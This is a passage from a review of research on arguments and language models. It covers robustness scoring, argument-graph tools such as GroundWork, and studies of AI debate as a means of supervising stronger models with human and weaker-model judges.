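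However, judges may agree because they share a mistaken idea of what counts as an attack, so their agreement does not establish that they are accurate. As a partial check, Misra and colleagues confirmed that their prompt could identify pairs of points and counterpoints written by people. They also found that GRASP scores do not correlate with human ratings of convincingness, and they take this as support for treating an argument's robustness as separate from its persuasiveness. But the scores would also fail to correlate if they measured nothing useful. Ruling that out would require people to judge robustness directly, and Misra and colleagues say that such validation is still limited.

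### Joining a language model to an argument graph

Several systems use an argument graph while the model works. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* describes two earlier ones. The first, by Federico Castagna and colleagues, guides the model's answers with a program that evaluates argument graphs. The second, by Gabriel Freedman and colleagues, turns the model's reasoning into a graph and uses a gradual semantics to calculate how strong the conclusion is.

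*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for professionals who have to argue from a collection of documents. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into six parts. If the claim is that a city should add protected bike lanes, the grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer injuries. The warrant, which connects the grounds to the claim, is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes, and its backing is road safety research. A qualifier limits the claim to busy roads, and what Toulmin calls a rebuttal states an exception, such as streets where losing a lane would delay ambulances. In an argument graph, this exception would be a counterargument.

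The system works as follows:

1. The user uploads documents. The model extracts these parts from them and records where each came from. This first graph stays fixed.
2. The user copies parts into a second, editable graph, writes new ones and links them.
3. The model searches for evidence and proposes further parts and links.
4. A proposal enters the editable graph only if the user accepts it.
5. The user marks parts as confirmed, questioned or rejected, and can overrule the model's view of whether something counts for or against a claim.

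With the graph, the user can trace a claim back to a sentence in a document and see which objections still have no reply. In an ordinary chat, the user would have to find all this in the text. The graph also keeps corrections, so a student who knows that the yoga classes clash with lectures could mark the yoga argument as rejected once, instead of reminding the model in every message.

GroundWork does not calculate which claims are acceptable, but a gradual semantics would show how a correction affects their strength. Under DF-QuAD, with the base scores used earlier, the advice to join has a strength of 0.66. If the student lowers the base score of the yoga argument from 0.7 to 0.2, the strength of the anxiety objection rises to 0.48 and that of the advice falls to 0.42.

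Vink and colleagues evaluated GroundWork with four experts, from consulting, product development, law and immunology. The experts distinguished between the role a piece of evidence played in an argument and how trustworthy it was, which depended on factors such as its source and age. A study this small can show that experts find the structure usable, but not that it leads them to better conclusions. A graph built by a model can also have wrong or missing arrows, and the F1 scores for recovering arrows suggest that users would need to check the graph.

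PERSUASIO shows that access to a graph does not ensure a high formal ranking. Its three retrieval set-ups took examples of attacks and supports from a graph, but did not use the graph to work out which of their own claims were undefeated. Two of them had the highest perceived persuasiveness but ranked only 13th and 14th formally. Other systems plan for objections without a graph. In *ARGUS* (Hu, 2026), a model lists an expected objection for each part of an essay so that it can answer the objection in advance. Language models preferred the resulting essays, but Hu did not test them on people.

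### Whether the true answer has the advantage

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to ask whether better arguments win. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question before a less capable judge, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, debate could help people supervise systems that know more than they do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners or only supported exploratory research. People chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group,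 a single model argued for one of the answers, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

These percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people in the debate group, and 41 and then 39 from 80 people in the other group. The debate group started well below chance, and its final score does not differ significantly from the other group's (p ≈ 0.25 on a chi-square test). Two further groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it, and including them strengthens the evidence that debate helps. Across the three debate groups, 157 of 324 people (48%) were right before the debate and 190 (59%) afterwards, so about four in ten still chose the false answer.

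Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of the small model Gemma 3 from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of model judges discuss the debate, after instructing some judges to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up the correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong and outnumbered adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The same arguments may therefore be more effective with a more varied audience.

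Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. In their version of debate, one model solves a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge performed better when given the critic's response as well as the first model's defence of its solution than when given the defence alone. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, which tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. The pattern is plausible, but five combinations are too few to establish it as a rule.

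Elasky and colleagues also removed the rounds in which the two sides reply to each other, and the judge did about as well without them. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics problems, also reports no benefit from rebuttals. Nearly all the gain came from the first counterargument. This may be because the judge could see the problem and the proposed solution, so it could check a criticism without hearing the reply. When a judge cannot check a claim, such as one about a medicine's side effects, the reply may be the only way to find out that an objection is wrong.
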